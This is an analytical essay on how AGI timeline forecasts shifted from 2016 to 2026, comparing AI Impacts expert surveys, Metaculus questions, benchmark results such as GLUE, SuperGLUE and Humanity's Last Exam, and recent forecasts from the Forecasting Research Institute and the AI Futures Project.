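Katja Grace and her colleagues repeated their 2016 survey twice, with nearly the same questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second round, for which they contacted about 4,271 authors from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added authors from four more venues. All three rounds used the same strict definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table combines the 2016 results with the later ones from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

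| Survey | Replies | 10% chance, every task | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Human scores newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 | ImageNet |
| June–August 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 | SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 | None of these tests |

The expected date moved two years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 forecasts, from 2061 to 2059. AI Impacts described the 2022 forecast as about eight years shorter because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the two forecasts. Small corrections to the code and data later changed 2059 to 2060, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of the 2023 results.

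People who call AGI a near-term prospect usually mean something closer to the 10% column. The 10% date moved four years later while machines were passing the language tests. In 2023 it was still two years later than in 2016, although only four years away. For the question about occupations, too, the 50% date was earlier in 2023 than in 2016, but the 10% date was later.

A different team surveyed researchers in 2019, the year machines passed GLUE's human baseline. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked newly contacted researchers about a reworded milestone, machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks, and they gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and that group's date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. Neither result suggests that the language scores had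 made researchers expect these milestones sooner.

A flat forecast doesn't prove that researchers ignored the scores, since someone who already expected machines to pass SQuAD by 2018 would learn little about AGI when they did. There is some evidence that researchers did expect a lot of progress. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review of these forecasts in Asterisk, expresses astonishment that the 2016 respondents had expected AI to be writing high-school history essays by about 2023. It is much less impressed by the 2022 respondents, who had expected AI to need until about 2027 to write simple Python code, which chatbots were doing within a year or so. The language scores may therefore have arrived roughly when researchers expected them, whereas ChatGPT came as a surprise.

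The thirteen-year shift seems to be real. The larger sample doesn't explain it, because researchers from the four new venues answered much like those from the original two. The form of the question doesn't explain it either. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, and people asked to give the chance for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both waits were shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved by only one year on average, but most of those tasks were less than ten years off, so one year was a larger share of the wait.

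The surveys can't show why researchers changed their expected dates. Between the last two rounds, companies released ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's first two Claude models. Thousands of people also signed public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers could have changed their dates because of what the models did, or because colleagues they respected had started to worry.

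The forecasts have also been wrong by large margins. In 2023, survey respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. AI solved one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one by 2040. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what researchers believed than of when AGI will arrive.

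### Metaculus and the spring of 2022

Surveys more than a year apart can't date a change of opinion precisely. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, updates its estimates continuously. Two of its questions concern AGI. The user Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the wording, which requires a single system to do four things:

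1. Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd pronoun puzzles.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
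4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The second item is nearly the same as a SuperGLUE task. DeBERTa scored 95.9% on SuperGLUE's version of the puzzles in January 2021, so a machine had arguably met one of the four conditions. But DeBERTa's developers had fine-tuned a copy of the model for that task, and systems made of specialised parts don't qualify under the question's terms. A qualifying system has to be unified enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

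Metaculus forecasters pushed back their expected date for AGI in the year after DeBERTa's result. In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a discussion apparently about the same forecast, a commenter recalled that the date had moved from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. Nobody in the discussion could say why, though one suggestion was that OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4.

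In April 2022, the date fell from the 2040s to 2033 in about a week. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) connects the fall to the announcements of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and Google's large language model PaLM, and to the Chinchilla paper, which argued that developers could get better results from the same computing power. The blog's author was not convinced that this news justified halving the expected wait, since he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the previous decade. He also suspected that the site's AI forecasters had been influenced by LessWrong, a forum many of them read, where a prominent writer had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon.

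The expected date for the harder question also moved earlier. Matthew_Barnett (2020) posted the question in August 2020 as *When will the first general AI system be devised*. According to the copy on Manifold, under the same title, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to identify it as an AI. It must also have some general skill with robots. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2062 as the date forecasters expected in 2020. Roser (2023), in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, found that the date moved about a decade earlier in the spring of 2022 and was 2040 that November.

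Much of the movement on Metaculus therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the expected dates as of 31 October 2022 as 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strict one. By March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, they had fallen to about 2025 and 2033, according to *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023). ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably caused most of the fall after October 2022. Large general-purpose models that few people outside the field had used are the most likely cause of the earlier fall.

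The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in the summer of 2022 could also have known about PaLM and DALL-E 2, but they still gave 2060 as their expected date. A third group, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), was more doubtful still. In a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 21% chance that he would by 2050. All three groups had access to much the same news, so the size of each group's reaction must have depended largely on who was in it.

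The Metaculus forecasts were also inconsistent with each other. A commenter on Chris_Leong's post noticed that users expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, about 43 months after weakly general AI, but expected the stricter form of general AI about eight years after the weak form. This implied that superintelligence would arrive years before AGI. Another commenter fitted a straight line to the site's past estimates and found that the expected date was moving 5.5 years earlier each year, which put AGI on 9 October 2025. Using only the data from 2022 on, he got 31 October 2023. The question was still open after both dates had passed.

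### GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

The general-purpose models that moved forecasts did poorly on SuperGLUE, a test that specialised systems had just beaten. GPT-3 scored 71.8 in 2020, 18 points below the human score and almost exactly BERT's score from a year earlier. But BERT had to be fine-tuned separately for each task, while GPT-3 was a single network that did all eight tasks when given 32 examples of each in its input.

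ChatGPT scored 58.0 on COPA, SuperGLUE's two-choice task about causes and effects, where guessing gives 50. People had scored 100 and DeBERTa 98.4. ChatGPT's low score may partly reflect how testers posed the questions, but anyone who judged progress by that score would have seen ChatGPT as a large step backwards. Yet ChatGPT seems to have changed far more minds than DeBERTa, which few people outside the field had heard of.

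One reason is that anybody could try it. An anonymous commenter on Chris_Leong's post wrote that announcements of AI breakthroughs had always sounded like hype, and that "direct access is the only way to know the difference" between a system like GPT-4 and one like IBM's Watson.

Trying ChatGPT on people's own work is arguably a better test of whether it can do their jobs than a benchmark is. Suppose that an accountant tries it on 20 tasks from her work and it does 12 of them acceptably. Her estimate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, far larger than that of a leaderboard score. But no benchmark maker chose the tasks, and no developer trained a copy of the system for them. Raji and colleagues had complained that benchmarks like GLUE were samples of whatever data happened to be available. Millions of people were now testing the system on their own tasks, though fluent answers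 could easily fool them when they didn't know how to check the work.

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and still incomplete version of an AGI. Because any published benchmark might have been in GPT-4's training data, they relied mainly on new problems of their own, in subjects from mathematics to law. They also used human exams, and reported that GPT-4 got about 80% of the multiple-choice questions right on the US medical licensing exam and more than 70% on the bar exam.

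Exams have a much better human baseline than GLUE or SQuAD, because thousands of motivated candidates have prepared for them for months. It is less clear what a machine's exam score means. Chollet's objection to chess applies to exams too, since a person who can answer questions about drug interactions has usually also learned to talk to a patient, and a language model may not have. But the objection is weaker against GPT-4 than it was against the ImageNet networks, because the same model passed exams in many unrelated subjects without being trained specifically for any of them.

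### One line for all human scores

Many readers of policy reports saw the old specialised systems and the new general ones together, on a single chart. The original version comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*. They took well-known benchmarks, including ImageNet, SQuAD, GLUE and Switchboard (the telephone calls on which Microsoft had tested its speech system), and rescaled each so that its first machine score sits at −1 and its human score at 0. The formula that does this is

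$$y_t=\frac{s_t-h}{h-s_0}$$

where $s_t$ is the best machine score at time $t$, $s_0$ is the first one and $h$ is the human score. Suppose that GLUE's line starts with OpenAI's first GPT model at 72.8. With people at 87.1, BERT's 80.5 becomes −0.46 and XLNet's 88.4 becomes +0.09. Every benchmark turns into a line that climbs from −1 and crosses the same horizontal line when machines pass people.

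The rescaled chart doesn't show whose scores set the human level, or how much that choice matters. The zero line is Karpathy's score on ImageNet, and the score of crowdworkers voting in groups of five on GLUE. If the ImageNet results are scaled from the winning 2010 error of 28.2%, GoogLeNet in 2014 scores −0.07, just below Karpathy. If the less practised annotator A2 sets the human level instead, the same network scores +0.33, well above it.

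It also makes progress look faster on tests where machines started close to people. Suppose machines gain five points a year on each of two tests. On the first, they start 50 points behind people and need ten years to catch up. On the second, released later, they start ten points behind and need two years, so the second line is five times as steep. This could explain part of the chart's apparent acceleration, but probably not all of it, since the gains on GLUE were also fast in raw points.

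The chart also combines results from different systems, so a reader who sees six lines cross zero might wrongly imagine a single system that had outperformed people at six tasks. A network that had passed the human score on ImageNet could not transcribe a telephone call or answer a question about a paragraph.

Kiela and colleagues wrote that the field was far from human-like language models, though one "might be forgiven for thinking" it had already produced them. They argued, partly from the chart, that fixed tests stop being useful too quickly. They proposed a website on which people write questions to fool a current model, other people check the answers, and developers train the next model on the results. On one set of questions collected this way, models that scored above 90% on ordinary inference tests could not exceed 50%, where guessing among three answers gives 33%. Like ImageNet-A,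 these tests favour people by design.

Their data then reached policymakers through the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which extended the chart with newer tests of general-purpose models, such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the chart again, with a caption noting that some of the earlier results came from systems that were not general-purpose and that the people who set the human baseline on recent tests were often experts. The horizontal line for human performance therefore represents different kinds of people over time, starting with amateurs and crowdworkers and ending with scientists.

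*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reprints the chart as evidence that benchmarks saturate ever faster, which is close to the chart's original purpose. The later results on the chart are much stronger evidence about AGI than the earlier ones, because a single model that answers graduate questions in physics, chemistry and biology has something like the breadth that the definition of AGI requires. None of the systems from 2015 to 2019 had that breadth.

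### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different things. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 AI researchers for a March 2025 report. According to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, although people often cite the result as a forecast that AGI is far away. A researcher who expected a new method in 2028 and AGI in 2030 would belong to the 76%. The result is therefore compatible with that of a smaller 2024 survey, cited in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, in which 63% of AI researchers expected AGI within 20 years.

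In a February 2026 comment in Nature, some academics argued that current models already have general intelligence. Their conclusion depends on defining it as roughly the breadth and competence of an ordinary person, who also makes mistakes and knows little about most subjects.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts made at about the same time, in April and May, using a far more demanding definition of AGI. The definition requires a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

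Those two dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. To include it, one needs the year by which the chance reaches 62.5% on the experts' conditional forecast, because

$$0.8\times 0.625=0.5$$

The experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, so a straight line between the two puts the unconditional date at about 2057. This estimate treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, but it shows how much the condition matters.

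The latest dates look like this side by side:

| Who, and when they answered | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | A system beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
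| Metaculus users, late 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and other tests, some with robots | April 2030 |

The last figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its forecast was 2033 in October 2025 and 2032 in April 2026. The forecast for the weak question moved later for a while, from about 2025 in March 2023 to October 2027 in October 2025. Chatbots could by then do the SAT problems and the pronoun puzzles, so the delay probably had more to do with the remaining conditions, such as playing Montezuma's Revenge, which AI companies have little to gain from demonstrating.

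Even specialists confuse these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the 2047 and 2060 dates from Grace's surveys, but describes the milestone as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. That definition, which is much easier to meet, comes from Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey. The 2047 date from 2023 and the 2050 date from 2026 come from different people answering different questions, so comparing them can't show whether experts' expectations moved earlier or later.

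Forecasts can be safely compared only when the same people answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute has such a comparison, though it is about AI's impact and not about AGI. Its experts used a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose only slightly, from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 nine months later, despite fast progress over that period.

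The panel also seems to have underestimated near-term progress. It forecast the length of the longest software tasks that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median forecasts were between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

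Benchmark scores rose much faster than any of these expectations moved. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, was released in January 2025 after models had saturated easier exams. The best model in the original paper answered 8% correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2%. It was allowed to use tools, which may account for some of the 66-point gain. The questions cover so many specialities that no single person could supply a human baseline as Karpathy did for ImageNet.

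*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which tracks individual professional forecasters, shows them moving to earlier dates for AGI in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025 and earlier ones again in 2026. Voss reports that in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date from 2027 to 2034.

By 10 November he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had become much more alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone is narrower than AGI, so the forecast doesn't directly contradict the 2034 date. Even Kokotajlo, who had been the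 most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at only 50%.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.
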